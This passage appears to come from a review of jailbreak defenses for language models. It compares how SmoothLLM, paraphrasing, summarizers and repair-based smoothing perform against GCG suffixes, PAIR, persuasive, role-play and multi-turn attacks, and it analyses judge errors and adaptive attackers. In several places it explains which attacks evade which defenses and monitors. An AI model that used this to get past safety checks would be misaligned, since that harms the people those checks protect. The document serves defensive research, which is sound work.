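In Zeng and colleagues' table, Llama 2 gained far more from paraphrasing and retokenization than the GPT models did. Shetty and colleagues tested both defenses on Llama 2 again, with GPT-4 as the paraphraser and 40% of the tokenizer's merges skipped. Their results for the drunk-style prompt were quite different:

| Model | Version from | No defense | SmoothLLM | Paraphrasing | Retokenization |
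|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | January 2024 | 21% | 17% | 44% | not tested |
| GPT-3.5 | November 2023 | 45% | 12% | 27% | not tested |
| Llama 2 7B | July 2023 | 31% | 90% | 42% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | 76% | 92% | 60% | not tested |
| Mistral 7B | May 2024 | 90% | 93% | 82% | 77% |

Retokenization lowered the attack success rate on Llama 2 by 3 points, compared with 68 in the earlier test. Paraphrasing raised it by 11 points, whereas in the earlier test it lowered it by 58. The earlier figures may still be correct, because the two tests used different attacks. But the later results show that Llama 2's large gains from these defenses were not a general result of its being a weaker model.

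Paraphrasing also raised the attack success rate on GPT-4, from 21% to 44%. Shetty and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 understands paraphrased attacks better because of its "superior language modelling ability". That could explain why paraphrasing failed to stop the attack, but not why the attack worked about twice as often as with no defense, since GPT-4 could presumably understand the original prompts too. The paraphrases may have put some requests in milder words that GPT-4 was less likely to refuse.

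The rise from 31% to 90% on Llama 2 under SmoothLLM is harder to explain. It is much larger than the increases that random noise alone produced in Vega and colleagues' tests of plain harmful requests. The wrapper may have misclassified some replies. A model imitating a drunk person may refuse without using any stock refusal phrases, and a wrapper that checks only for those phrases would count the refusal as a jailbreak. The paper does not specify how the wrapper classified the ten replies before the vote.

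SmoothLLM worked well when Shetty and colleagues changed the models instead of only the prompt. They fine-tuned the three open models on messages written by drunk people, which also made the models more likely to answer harmful requests. SmoothLLM then lowered the success rate from 51% to 20% on Llama 2, from 63% to 21% on Llama 3.1 and from 74% to 14% on Mistral. On a fine-tuned GPT-4, it lowered the rate by 22 points, from 41% to 19%, compared with 4 points against the drunk-style prompt on the ordinary version.

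A short round of fine-tuning on casual messages is unlikely to have made GPT-4 much worse at reading damaged text, so the difference between 4 and 22 points probably comes from how the attack got the model to comply, not from GPT-4's capability.

### Six newer open models

Pratap and colleagues audited six defenses in August 2026, on open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. The oldest models were Phi-4 (December 2024) and DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025). The other four came out in late 2025 or 2026.

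The 100 meaning-based jailbreak prompts came from more than 40 public sources, including Reddit, GitHub and Discord. Nobody had tuned them to get past the defenses. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, judged the answers, and three people checked some of its decisions.

Before looking at the results, the researchers wrote down what must be true of an attack for each defense to work, and what would happen if it were not. SmoothLLM depends on the attack using a suffix that stops working when a few characters are changed. For attacks without such a suffix, they predicted that the model would answer the altered copies much as it answered the original prompt, and that the attack success rate would stay at or above its undefended level no matter how many copies were used in the majority vote.

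Five of the defenses faced the 100 single prompts:

- SmoothLLM used ten copies, each with 10% of the characters swapped.
- Semantic Smoothing made seven rewrites that preserve meaning, such as paraphrases, summaries and translations, and took a vote on the answers.
- Self-Denoised Smoothing hid 30% of the tokens at random and had the model fill the gaps, then took a vote over seven such reconstructions.
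- Erase-and-Check deleted text from the end of the prompt and ran a safety filter on what remained.
- A perplexity filter looked for statistically unusual text.

The table shows the attack success rates:

| Model | No defense | SmoothLLM | Semantic Smoothing | Self-Denoised Smoothing | Erase-and-Check | Perplexity filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.1 30B | 56% | 49% | 62.5% | 28% | 43% | 52% |
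| Phi-4 14B | 24% | 38% | 32% | 36% | 20% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0% | 4% | 1.5% | 0% | 11% | 1.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4% | 5% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 13.3% | 15.2% | 16.0% | 10.7% | 13.2% | 11.5% |

On average, SmoothLLM and Semantic Smoothing made the models slightly less safe. But four of the six models refused all 100 prompts without any defense, so their attack success rates could only stay at zero or rise. The average rate for Granite and Phi-4 rose from 40% to 43.5% with SmoothLLM and 47.3% with Semantic Smoothing, but fell to 32% with Self-Denoised Smoothing.

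That last improvement came entirely from Granite, whose rate fell by half, too large a change to be due to chance. Phi-4's rate rose by 12 points under the same defense. Pratap and colleagues point out that the natural way to fill the gaps in a role-play prompt is to restore the role-play, so the defense can rebuild the attack. But hiding some of the words may have removed enough of the role-play for Granite to start refusing.

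The increase on Phi-4 under SmoothLLM, from 24% to 38%, is the largest in the table. Pratap and colleagues think the noise disturbed the surface features that Phi-4 had learned to associate with refusal. In Vega and colleagues' tests, the older Phi 3 models were also among the most sensitive to random character changes, which supports this idea.

The result is uncertain, though. A difference this large between two sets of 100 prompts would occur by chance about 3% of the time, and the audit compared 30 pairs of model and defense without correcting for multiple comparisons. The perplexity filter can block a prompt but not alter one, so it cannot cause a jailbreak. Yet the attack success rate on Gemma 4 was 5% with the filter and zero without it. Variation between runs or mistakes by the judge must have caused that difference, and could also have contributed to the rise on Phi-4.

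Voting could also raise the attack success rate without any weakening of refusal, because it amplifies whichever response the model tends to give. If Phi-4 complied with many prompts on most but not all attempts, a vote over ten unaltered copies would have raised the rate too. Running that vote would have separated the effect of voting from the effect of noise.

The Erase-and-Check results fit the prediction that these attacks have no weak spot. The attacks' average success rate was the same whether the defense considered deleting 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt. The 50% setting covered an average of 198 tokens, so the harmful content was evidently not confined to the end.

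The audit confirms that perturbation gives little protection against many ordinary jailbreak prompts, including on newer models. It does not test whether capability is the reason. Pratap and colleagues did not relate the results to the models' general performance, and only two of the models could show a benefit.

### Room for improvement

Robey and colleagues' PAIR test on Llama 2 had the same limitation as their suffix test on GPT-4, because the attack rarely worked even without a defense. SmoothLLM lowered PAIR's success rate from 4% to 1%, a drop of three percentage points out of a possible four.

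The choice between absolute and relative reductions can even reverse a comparison:

| Model | PAIR, no defense | PAIR, SmoothLLM | Reduction in points | Share of success removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 82% | 47% | 35 | 43% |
| Llama 2 7B | 4% | 1% | 3 | 75% |
| GPT-3.5 | 76% | 12% | 64 | 84% |
| GPT-4 | 50% | 25% | 25 | 50% |

Vicuna gained more than GPT-4 in percentage points, which fits the claim about stronger models, but GPT-4 gained slightly more as a share of the attacks that originally worked. The four models don't fall in order of capability on either measure.

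At the other extreme, some models, like Alpaca-7B in Jain and colleagues' tests, have few refusals for a defense to restore. In *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested 59 models with at most 5 billion parameters and found that 22 complied with more than half of the harmful requests when asked directly.

Zeng and colleagues' three models had nearly equal undefended rates, but in the later tests these rates range from zero to 90%.

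### The kind of attack

The effect of changing the attack can be larger than the effect of changing the model. In the same set of tests, with the same settings, Robey and colleagues ran SmoothLLM against suffixes from GCG:

| Model | GCG, no defense | GCG, SmoothLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 58% | 1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 2% | 1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 34% | 1% |
| GPT-4 | 1% | 0% |

On Vicuna, SmoothLLM removed 98% of the suffix attack's success but only 43% of PAIR's. The model and the defense were the same, so the difference must come from the attacks. This difference is far larger than the one between Vicuna and GPT-4 under PAIR.

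Results for GPT-3.5 vary just as much among attacks that contain no fragile suffix. SmoothLLM lowered the success rate by 64 percentage points for PAIR, 33 for the drunk-style prompt and 2 for the coding task. In Zeng and colleagues' test of persuasive prompts, the rate fell by 6 to 18 points, depending on how the defense changed the characters.

Differences in attack type can create a misleading trend across papers. Suffixes that researchers found on open models seldom worked on GPT-4, so testing a defense on GPT-4 usually requires a meaning-based attack. On Vicuna, researchers could use either kind. Someone who pools the published results will therefore tend to compare suffix attacks on weaker models with meaning-based attacks on stronger ones. The defenses will look worse on the stronger models even if capability makes no difference.

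Existing defenses also performed poorly on weaker models once the attacks became more varied. In *A Comprehensive Study of Jailbreak Attack versus Defense for Large Language Models*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested nine attacks against seven defenses, including SmoothLLM and random dropping, on Vicuna-7B, Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5. They left out GPT-4 because of the cost, after preliminary tests on GPT-3.5 alone had taken 79,314 queries. They concluded that every defense except one, which uses a second model as a safety check, either failed to stop jailbreaks or blocked too many harmless prompts.

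In 2026, Wang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for small models. Prompt-level defenses gave inconsistent results across models and attacks. These defenses can therefore also fail on models less capable than GPT-4.

A model that refuses one kind of attack may still comply with another. DeepSeek-R1 refused all 100 single prompts in the 2026 audit, but when Pratap and colleagues spread harmful requests over four turns of conversation, 75.7% of attacks on it succeeded. They succeeded even though the audit's sixth defense, a monitor that checked the conversation after each turn, was running. Across all six models, the monitor flagged only 12% of the successful jailbreaks. The success rate of this attack ranged from 5% on OLMo 3.1 to 75.7% on DeepSeek-R1, so with a different attack, the audit would have had more models on which a defense could show a benefit.

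### Safety training

Safety training affects both how often an attack works and how easily a defense can restore a refusal. Xu and colleagues tested versions of Vicuna and Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters each. Although Vicuna is itself a Llama model fine-tuned on conversations, Llama 2 was much harder to jailbreak, which they attribute mainly to Meta's safety training.

The results for small models in Wang and colleagues' study are consistent with this. Vulnerability depended more on how developers had trained a model than on its size. In most cases, models trained only on example answers were 10% to 40% more robust than counterparts also trained on preferences between answers. More training therefore does not always make a model safer, even when it is meant to improve its behavior.

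These results measure the models' vulnerability without a defense, so they do not show how well a defense would work. But they make it more plausible that Llama 2's large gains in Zeng and colleagues' table came from safety training rather than low capability.

But safety training cannot easily explain why the drunk-style prompt kept working on GPT-4 under SmoothLLM. Without a defense, GPT-4 refused that prompt more often than GPT-3.5 did, so it seems to have had a stronger tendency to refuse. The requests that still succeeded may not have been harmful enough for GPT-4 to refuse them in any wording. Alternatively, GPT-4 may have been better at recovering the meaning of the damaged text, as Zeng and colleagues would predict. Sending GPT-4 the same requests without the drunk-style instruction, both damaged and undamaged, would help distinguish these explanations.

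### Parameter count and capability

Parameter count is a poor measure of capability in these comparisons. OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4, and models of the same size can differ greatly in performance and safety. In the audit, attacks on undefended models succeeded 56% of the time against Granite, which has 30 billion parameters, and 0% of the time against Gemma 4, which has 31 billion.

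Niloy and Rahaman's *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (November 2026) compared seven open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Larger models tended to be somewhat safer without a defense, with a rank correlation of −0.64. With only seven models, a correlation that strong would arise by chance about 12% of the time, so the result doesn't settle whether size matters. The comparison does show that training can outweigh size, since attacks succeeded on 62% of prompts to the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and on 31% of prompts to a Llama model less than half its size.

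A better test would hold the developer and the training method constant. Researchers could give several models from one family the same jailbreak prompts, then apply the same wrapper. They would also need to measure how well each model reads harmless text damaged in the same way, and how often it refuses the harmful requests without a jailbreak. If protection fell as reading ability rose, while refusal rates stayed about the same, that would be strong evidence for Zeng and colleagues' explanation.

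Among the tests described here, the comparisons of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 come closest to isolating the effect of reading ability, but OpenAI changed much more than that between the two. The newest closed model version that Ren and colleagues or Shetty and colleagues name is from January 2024, so these results cannot establish whether the pattern extends to the leading models of 2025 and 2026. The open models in the 2026 audit are newer, but each comes from a different developer. Vega and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the same family, but they measured how noise affects plain harmful requests, not how well a defense stops jailbreaks.

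### Judge errors

Scoring errors can create a difference between weak and strong models, or hide a real one, because weak models produce more confused replies. Suppose the perturbation makes 60 of 100 jailbreak prompts unreadable to a weak model and 5 unreadable to a strong one. A judge that looks for harmful content will count the confused replies as blocked attacks, so the defense will seem to work better on the weak model. A scorer that searches for refusal phrases may count the same replies as successful jailbreaks, so the defense will seem to work worse on the weak model.

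Zeng and colleagues' results may contain both errors. Paraphrasing and retokenization helped Llama 2 most, and a strict judge scored the resulting answers. SmoothLLM relied on a phrase list and did not help Llama 2 at all.

Confused replies can also count as refusals if they include an apology. Xu and colleagues give the example "I'm sorry, I do not understand", which could lead a wrapper to reject a harmless question.

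Differences in how refusals are identified also complicate comparisons between open and closed models. For suffix attacks, Robey and colleagues used 13 phrases to identify refusals by open models and a much longer list for closed ones. Only the longer list includes "illegal", "legally" and "creativity", so a harmful answer with a legal warning could count as a jailbreak for Llama 2 but a refusal for GPT-4. If Zeng and colleagues used both lists, this could help explain why SmoothLLM seemed to protect the GPT models a little and Llama 2 not at all.

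Even punctuation can affect how models compare. Niloy and Rahaman first counted an answer as a jailbreak if it was at least 50 characters long and contained no listed refusal phrase. By this rule, attacks succeeded on 40.8% of prompts to Llama 3.1 8B but only 16.8% of prompts to the older Llama 3 8B. The listed phrases used straight apostrophes, but some models wrote "can’t" with a curly one. At least 80 of the 472 apparent jailbreaks across the seven models were refusals missed for this reason, and 49 of those came from Llama 3.1. When another language model judged the content of the answers, the two Llama models had nearly equal rates, 18.4% and 17.2%.

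The faulty rule also affects their test of paraphrasing, in which each model paraphrased its own prompts. The jailbreak success rate fell from 45% to 5% on Llama 3.1 and rose from 50% to 60% on Mistral. Each model was tested on 20 prompts, so the rise on Mistral is only two extra successes. In the main experiment, nearly half of the apparent jailbreaks on Llama 3.1 were really refusals. If the same was true of its nine successes without a defense here, only about five were real, and paraphrasing helped about half as much as it appeared to.

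The replacement judge had a separate label for confused replies, which avoids one common error. It still had to distinguish fully harmful answers from partly harmful ones, which contained heavy caveats or incomplete details. The average success rate across the seven models was 29.1% when both kinds were counted and 2.6% when only fully harmful answers were. Niloy and Rahaman have not yet validated this judge against human labels, and in a preliminary check, a non-expert found much less harm than the judge did.

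## Can more noise or more copies restore the protection?

If a defense protects a stronger model less, the operator can change more of each prompt or take a vote over more copies. Both adjustments work well against adversarial suffixes but much less well against meaning-based attacks. Noise heavy enough to break a meaning-based attack tends to ruin honest requests too, and adding copies only makes the vote more likely to match how the model already responds to most of them.

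### The usable range of noise

A defense's usable range is the range of noise levels that break an attack but leave a legitimate request readable. For a fragile suffix, this range is fairly wide. In the tests by Robey and colleagues, it ran from about 5%, which halved GCG's success rate, to somewhere below 20%, the level at which Llama 2 could no longer interpret some prompts.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra compare a GCG suffix to a cheat code, which a few wrong characters can spoil. A fluent prompt from PAIR works through its meaning and context, so it can keep working until noise makes it unreadable to the model. Roughly the same amount of noise makes an honest request unreadable. The PAIR prompt may even survive more noise than a short question, because a long persuasive prompt can repeat its point several times, whereas "Do you like apples?" loses its meaning once "apples" is illegible.

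Kumarappan and Mehrotra suggest changing more characters or using more copies to compensate for PAIR's resilience. But in their measurements, PAIR's success rate levelled off well above zero. If it levels off at 10%, changing more characters will not bring it down to 5%.

Results from Lin and colleagues give a rough idea of how narrow the range is. They measured SmoothLLM's effect on three attacks and on honest instructions. The third attack, AutoDAN-Turbo, automatically combines jailbreak strategies. The table shows how much of the original success rate or accuracy remained under SmoothLLM.

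| Model | Honest instructions | GCG suffixes | PAIR | AutoDAN-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 52% | 9% | 53% | 65% |
| Llama 2 | 46% | 2% | 50% | 77% |
| Qwen2.5 | 51% | 62% | 75% | 88% |
| GPT-3.5 | 70% | not tested | 61% | 88% |

On Vicuna and Llama 2, the noise stopped nearly all of the suffix attacks but also cut accuracy on benign instructions by about half. The meaning-based attacks held up at least as well as the benign instructions in every case except PAIR on GPT-3.5.

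The comparison probably exaggerates how many harmless requests became unreadable, because the benchmark checks whether an answer meets exact requirements. One instruction was to write a letter, entirely in lowercase, urging a friend to vote. After Lin and colleagues disrupted a few words of the instruction, Vicuna still wrote a letter about voting but used capitals, so the answer failed.

Noise can evidently weaken some fluent, meaning-based jailbreaks before it makes the request illegible. In Robey and colleagues' tests, changing only 5% of the characters stopped most PAIR attacks on GPT-3.5.

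### What honest users lose

Even noise that leaves a request readable makes the answers worse. Robey and colleagues tested SmoothLLM with 20 copies on two multiple-choice benchmarks, PIQA (everyday physical common sense) and OpenBookQA (elementary science).

| Benchmark and model | No defense | 2% patches | 5% patches | 5% swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA, Llama 2 | 76.7% | 72.6% | 70.3% | 64.3% |
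| PIQA, Vicuna | 77.4% | 73.2% | 71.9% | 66.1% |
| OpenBookQA, Llama 2 | 33.8% | 31.6% | 25.6% | 24.8% |
| OpenBookQA, Vicuna | 33.1% | 31.4% | 25.8% | 23.2% |

Guessing alone scores 50% on PIQA and 25% on OpenBookQA, so the raw drops in accuracy understate the losses. With 5% patches, Llama 2's accuracy on PIQA fell by 6.4 points, about a quarter of its advantage over guessing, and with 5% swaps it lost nearly half of that advantage. On OpenBookQA, both models scored close to chance after perturbation. Robey and colleagues describe the defended and undefended scores on this benchmark as particularly close, but the models had little accuracy above chance to lose.

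Swaps do more harm than patches because they spread the damage across the text, while a patch confines it to one place. Changing 5% of the characters at random alters nearly a quarter of five-letter words.

Extra copies do help honest users here. With 5% patches, Llama 2 scored 58.0% on PIQA with two copies and 70.3% with twenty.

### How capability affects the range

A stronger model usually tolerates more noise, so an operator can perturb its prompts more heavily before honest users notice. If the attack is a gibberish suffix, this should widen the range of usable noise levels. But a large share of suffix attacks survived on Qwen2.5, so the range may not always widen.

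A more capable model can understand both meaning-based attacks and honest requests through heavier noise. Increasing the noise until the strong model's honest users suffer as much as the weak model's may therefore only restore the original trade-off between blocking attacks and serving honest users. Zeng and colleagues had already set SmoothLLM's noise to 20%, and most persuasive attacks on GPT-4 still worked.

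Their results for the other two defenses show a similar trade-off. They measured the quality of GPT-4's ordinary answers with MT-Bench, which scores conversations out of 10:

| Defense on GPT-4 | MT-Bench score | Success rate of persuasive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.97 | 92% |
| Retokenization | 8.75 | 76% |
| Paraphrasing | 7.99 | 60% |

Retokenization barely lowered the score for honest users, as one would expect of a model that reads oddly split text well, but it also blocked few attacks. Paraphrasing blocked twice as many attacks but lowered the score more than four times as much. Reading ability helps less with that loss, because a model cannot restore a detail that the paraphrase left out.

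Zeng and colleagues ran MT-Bench only on GPT-4, so these scores do not show that weaker models lose more quality under the same defenses. Lin and colleagues' results suggest that a model's general performance is an imperfect guide to how much quality it loses under a defense. Qwen2.5 and GPT-3.5 followed instructions about equally well without a defense (61.6% and 63.2%), but under SmoothLLM Qwen2.5 fell to 31.3% and GPT-3.5 only to 44.0%.

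### Why more copies stop helping

More copies help the defender only if the attack fails on most of them. If it fails on 60% of copies, a majority vote over 11 copies blocks it 75% of the time, and a vote over 101 copies blocks it 98% of the time. If it fails on only 40%, the larger vote does worse, blocking the attack 2% of the time compared with 25% for the smaller one.

An operator might try to strengthen retokenization on GPT-4 by splitting each prompt in 11 different ways and taking a majority vote. Persuasion succeeded against a single retokenized copy 76% of the time. If every prompt had that same chance on every copy, the vote would raise the attack success rate to 97%. If some prompts always worked and the rest never did, the rate would stay at 76%. The vote would lower the rate only if many of the prompts that succeeded on a single copy would fail on most copies.

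More copies can partly substitute for more noise. Lin and colleagues derive how much noise a vote needs, assuming that the share of refused copies rises in proportion to the share of the prompt that the wrapper changes. If *L* is the rate of that rise, *N* the number of copies and ε the accepted risk that the attack gets through, the vote is safe enough when the share changed is at least

(1 / 2*L*) × (1 + √((2/*N*) × ln(1/ε))).

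Adding copies shrinks only the term with *N* in the formula. If the noise level is below 1/(2*L*), the attack still gets through on most copies, so no value of *N* can provide the guarantee. The next table uses two invented attacks and a 5% risk. Each extra 1% of noise raises the share of refused copies by 10 percentage points for the fragile attack and by 2 for the resilient one.

| Copies | Noise needed, fragile attack | Noise needed, resilient attack |
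|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.9% | 44% |
| 20 | 7.7% | 39% |
| 100 | 6.2% | 31% |
| Unlimited | 5.0% | 25% |

Even with unlimited copies, defending against the resilient attack requires more noise than the 20% at which Llama 2 could no longer interpret a prompt. The straight-line assumption also overstates the protection at high noise levels, because the curves that Kumarappan and Mehrotra measured flatten out.

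Lin and colleagues found that the attack success rate depended more on the amount of noise than on the number of copies. Their defense repairs the damaged copies before the model answers them. With ten copies, it lowered the success rate of GCG suffixes on Llama 2 from 49.4% to between 0% and 0.8%, depending on the type of noise. With two copies, the rate was between 0.5% and 1.0%, and the running time fell from 7.7 seconds to 1.6. Extra copies add little protection when a single copy nearly always breaks the attack.

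### Requiring near-unanimity

The operator can also change the voting rule. Robey and colleagues tried a variant of SmoothLLM that raises the threshold from one half to (*N* − 1)/*N*, so an attack has to succeed on all *N* copies to exceed it. In principle this is a big improvement. With ten copies, an attack that has a 70% chance of working on each copy wins an ordinary majority vote 85% of the time but succeeds on all ten only 3% of the time.

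This is also the variant that can answer the unaltered prompt. Under the rule as printed, it does so when the vote finds *no* jailbreak. That would be a serious flaw, because a suffix that failed on every damaged copy would then reach the model intact. The reported results fit the opposite rule, in which the wrapper answers the original prompt only if every copy gets past the model's refusals. Lin and colleagues state this opposite rule for their own defense, but require only a majority of copies to get past the refusals.

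The variant restored the quality of honest answers. On the instruction-following benchmark, it matched the undefended models at every noise level. Its effect on PAIR was less impressive:

| Model | No defense | Ordinary SmoothLLM | Near-unanimity variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 82% | 47% | 43% |
| Llama 2 | 4% | 1% | 2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 76% | 12% | 10% |
| GPT-4 | 50% | 25% | 25% |

If all the PAIR prompts were equally likely to succeed on any given copy, the stricter rule would have reduced every rate in the last column to well below 1%. The rates barely changed, so the prompts that beat the ordinary vote probably succeed on nearly every copy. A voting rule helps only when copies disagree, and they seem to disagree very little on these attacks.

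The stricter rule can also block honest users, because a single apparent refusal is enough to block a prompt. If each damaged copy of an honest request has a 2% chance of producing an apparent refusal, a ten-copy vote blocks the request 18% of the time and a twenty-copy vote 33% of the time. The instruction-following results suggest that such refusals are rare for innocuous tasks. Honest questions about medicine or computer security would be at greater risk, because a model may already be close to refusing them. The rule also lets the model answer the original, undamaged prompt if an attack avoids a refusal on every copy.

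### When the attacker knows the defense

The tests so far mostly used attack prompts written for an undefended model, but a real attacker may know which defense is in place. Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024), in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, studied how much this knowledge matters, using a deliberately trivial definition of harm. An answer was unsafe if it contained the word "purple" and safe otherwise, so there was no doubt about whether answers were judged correctly.

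The researchers had ChatGPT write 3,552 questions that invite the word "purple", such as what color red and blue make when mixed, and kept 285 for testing. They trained three models with about 7 billion parameters to avoid the word. All three avoided it on every test question, but suffixes from GCG made them use it at least 96% of the time.

Next, Kim and colleagues added paraphrasing by ChatGPT. They tested it first against the same fixed suffixes and then against an attacker who knew about the paraphrasing and had full access to the protected model. The table shows how often the word "purple" still appeared.

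| Model | Fixed suffixes | Attacker allows for paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, instruction-tuned | 0% | 89.8% |
| Vicuna | 0% | 62.5% |
| Llama 2 | 0.4% | 82.1% |

Paraphrasing therefore looked nearly perfect until the attacker took it into account. The experiment does not measure how often such an attack would obtain harmful help, because it tested whether models avoid a color word, not whether they refuse dangerous requests. It also does not test whether capability matters, because all three models were small. But if a defense fails to enforce such a simple rule, its success against fixed suffixes is weak evidence that it can enforce a more complicated one.

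In Robey and colleagues' test, by contrast, suffixes tuned against a stand-in for SmoothLLM did no better than ordinary ones. They needed a stand-in because GCG calculates how changes to a suffix would affect the model's output, and SmoothLLM's random changes and vote make that calculation impossible. The stand-in altered tokens instead of characters, so GCG tuned the suffixes against a different kind of noise from the one SmoothLLM uses.

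A paraphraser is a language model, so the wording of a prompt can influence what it does, whereas SmoothLLM's character changes are random and the prompt cannot steer them. This is an advantage for SmoothLLM, but the test covered only suffixes, the type of attack it handles best. Robey and colleagues' proof that GCG cannot directly attack SmoothLLM applies only to GCG and similar methods, and an attacker can use a different kind of attack.

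Lin and colleagues tried this with PAIR, which needs only the model's replies. They let it refine its prompts against models already protected by SmoothLLM:

| Model | No defense | SmoothLLM, fixed prompts | SmoothLLM, adapted prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 98% | 52% | 60% |
| Llama 2 | 12% | 6% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 32% | 24% | 28% |
| GPT-3.5 | 56% | 34% | 40% |

Adapting the prompts raised the success rate on all four models, by 2 to 8 percentage points. Every rate is an even number, which is consistent with 50 requests per model. If so, the largest increase was four requests. The gain is much smaller than in the purple experiment, partly because the fixed prompts kept at least half of their original success.

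## What can defenses use instead of a model's confusion?

Some defenses need a model to understand the prompt, so they should work better as models become more capable. They might reduce a prompt to its core request, have the model reason about intent before it answers, or use a separate classifier to judge prompts and answers for harm. The most direct evidence for this comes from classifiers, which caught more jailbreaks when their developer built them from larger models.

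### Reducing a prompt to its core request

Zeng and colleagues tried placing a summarizer in front of the model. The summarizer removes the persuasion from a prompt and passes on only the request, which the model then answers or refuses.

They built two versions of the summarizer. The basic one uses GPT-4 to state the prompt's core question. The tuned one is a GPT-3.5 model fine-tuned on 50 persuasive prompts, each paired with the plain harmful request behind it, and on summaries of 50 harmless instructions. Without the harmless examples, the summarizer might have turned every prompt into a harmful request. They also tested an instruction telling the model that it is not easily persuaded.

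The table shows how often persuasive prompts succeeded, with paraphrasing for comparison.

| Defense | Llama 2 7B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | MT-Bench score, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 94% | 92% | 8.97 |
| Paraphrasing | 34% | 58% | 60% | 7.99 |
| Instruction to resist persuasion | 30% | 12% | 38% | 8.85 |
| Basic summarizer | 22% | 42% | 46% | 6.51 |
| Tuned summarizer | 2% | 4% | 2% | 6.65 |

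A faithful paraphrase keeps a prompt's reasons for complying along with its request. In the paper's printed example, GPT-4 still gave a harmful answer to the paraphrased emotional appeal. When the tuned summarizer cut the same prompt to one line stating the dangerous request, GPT-4 refused it.

Besides removing the framing, the tuned summarizer had evidently learned from fine-tuning to recover the blunt request behind a softened one. In the example, a prompt for only a high-level description became a request for instructions in the summary. The basic summarizer had no such training and probably kept more of the soft wording, which would explain why it did much worse even though it used the more capable model.

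With the basic summarizer, the attack success rate was 24 percentage points higher on GPT-4 than on Llama 2, about the same gap as with paraphrasing. The tuned summarizer closed the gap, apparently because all three models refuse these requests when they are stated plainly. The tuned summarizer would do little to protect a model like Alpaca-7B, which answers most plainly stated harmful requests.

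The instruction to resist persuasion also relies on the model's understanding, but with it in place, attacks succeeded 26 percentage points more often on GPT-4 than on GPT-3.5. That difference is too large to be chance in a test of 50 requests. A defense that relies on understanding therefore doesn't automatically work better on a stronger model.

The tuned summarizer also worked against attacks that were not in its training data. With it, PAIR succeeded at most 6% of the time and GCG at most 8% on all three models. Hand-written role-play templates succeeded in 376 of 3,850 attempts on Claude 2 without the summarizer, and in none with it.

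The drawback is that ordinary answers get worse. GPT-4's MT-Bench score fell by 2.3 points, more than twice the loss from paraphrasing, and Claude 2's fell from 8.10 to 6.03. A summary can leave out details an honest user cares about, such as the length or tone of a poem.

A wrapper could avoid this loss by using the summary only to decide whether to block the prompt. *SAID* (2025) describes a defense of this kind. The model extracts the core intents from a prompt, and the wrapper tests each one with a short safety text in front of it. If the model refuses any of them, the wrapper rejects the original prompt. *SAID* justifies this strict rule by arguing that a missed attack is worse than an overcautious refusal.

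### Damaging the prompt and then repairing it

Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing, the defense that Lin and colleagues proposed in 2026, combines random damage with a model's ability to restore text. It has four steps:

1. The wrapper makes several copies of the prompt, typically ten, and damages each by changing characters or by inserting, replacing or deleting words.
2. It repairs each copy with one of seven operations: correcting the spelling, changing verb tenses, substituting synonyms, translating, summarizing, paraphrasing or reformatting.
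3. The model answers every repaired copy, and a judge marks each answer as an acceptance or a refusal.
4. If more than half are acceptances, the wrapper returns the model's answer to the original prompt. Otherwise it returns one of the refusals.

The wrapper can pick the repair operation at random or use a small neural network to choose it. Training rewards this network for blocking attacks and preserving useful answers to harmless prompts.

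The guarantee depends on the voting condition described earlier, which requires the model to refuse each copy with high enough probability. Lin and colleagues argue that repair makes this condition easier to meet. If an attack fails after *k* changes to a prompt of *M* characters, noise alone has to change a fraction *k*/*M* of the characters. If the repair makes Δ of those changes, the noise needed falls to (*k* − Δ)/*M*. For example, if an attack on a 200-character prompt fails after 20 changes, the defense needs 10% noise without repair, but only 6% if the repair makes eight of the changes.

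In this argument, every change the repair makes counts as damage to the attack. That is reasonable for a gibberish suffix, which the repair replaces with ordinary words, but doubtful for a meaning-based attack, because a paraphrase can change most of the characters without changing the meaning.

The results fit this distinction. When the trained network chose the repairs, GCG suffixes never succeeded on Vicuna or Llama 2 and succeeded 1% of the time on Qwen2.5. The next table covers the two meaning-based attacks. "Reworded" refers to Semantic Smoothing, which uses the same kinds of rewording without damaging the prompt first.

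| Model | PAIR, no defense | PAIR, reworded | PAIR, damaged and repaired | AutoDAN-Turbo, no defense | AutoDAN-Turbo, reworded | AutoDAN-Turbo, damaged and repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 98% | 22% | 20% | 80% | 44% | 38% |
| Llama 2 | 12% | 4% | 2% | 31% | 6% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5 | 32% | 14% | 10% | 60% | 46% | 38% |
| GPT-3.5 | 56% | 24% | 12% | 64% | 38% | 31% |

Most of the protection came from the rewording, and the damage added between 2 and 12 points. Repair can also restore a role-play. In one printed example, the repaired prompt still addressed the model as a security expert with an urgent task, though the model refused it. AutoDAN-Turbo kept about half or more of its success on every model except Llama 2, so some meaning-based attacks evidently survive both steps.

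The choice of repair mattered more than the damage. With randomly chosen repairs, PAIR succeeded on 36% of requests to Vicuna and 20% to Qwen2.5, compared with 20% and 10% when the trained network chose them. This protection may not extend to attacks unlike those in the network's training data. In the August 2026 audit by Pratap and colleagues, Semantic Smoothing did not help, on average, against jailbreak prompts collected from public sources.

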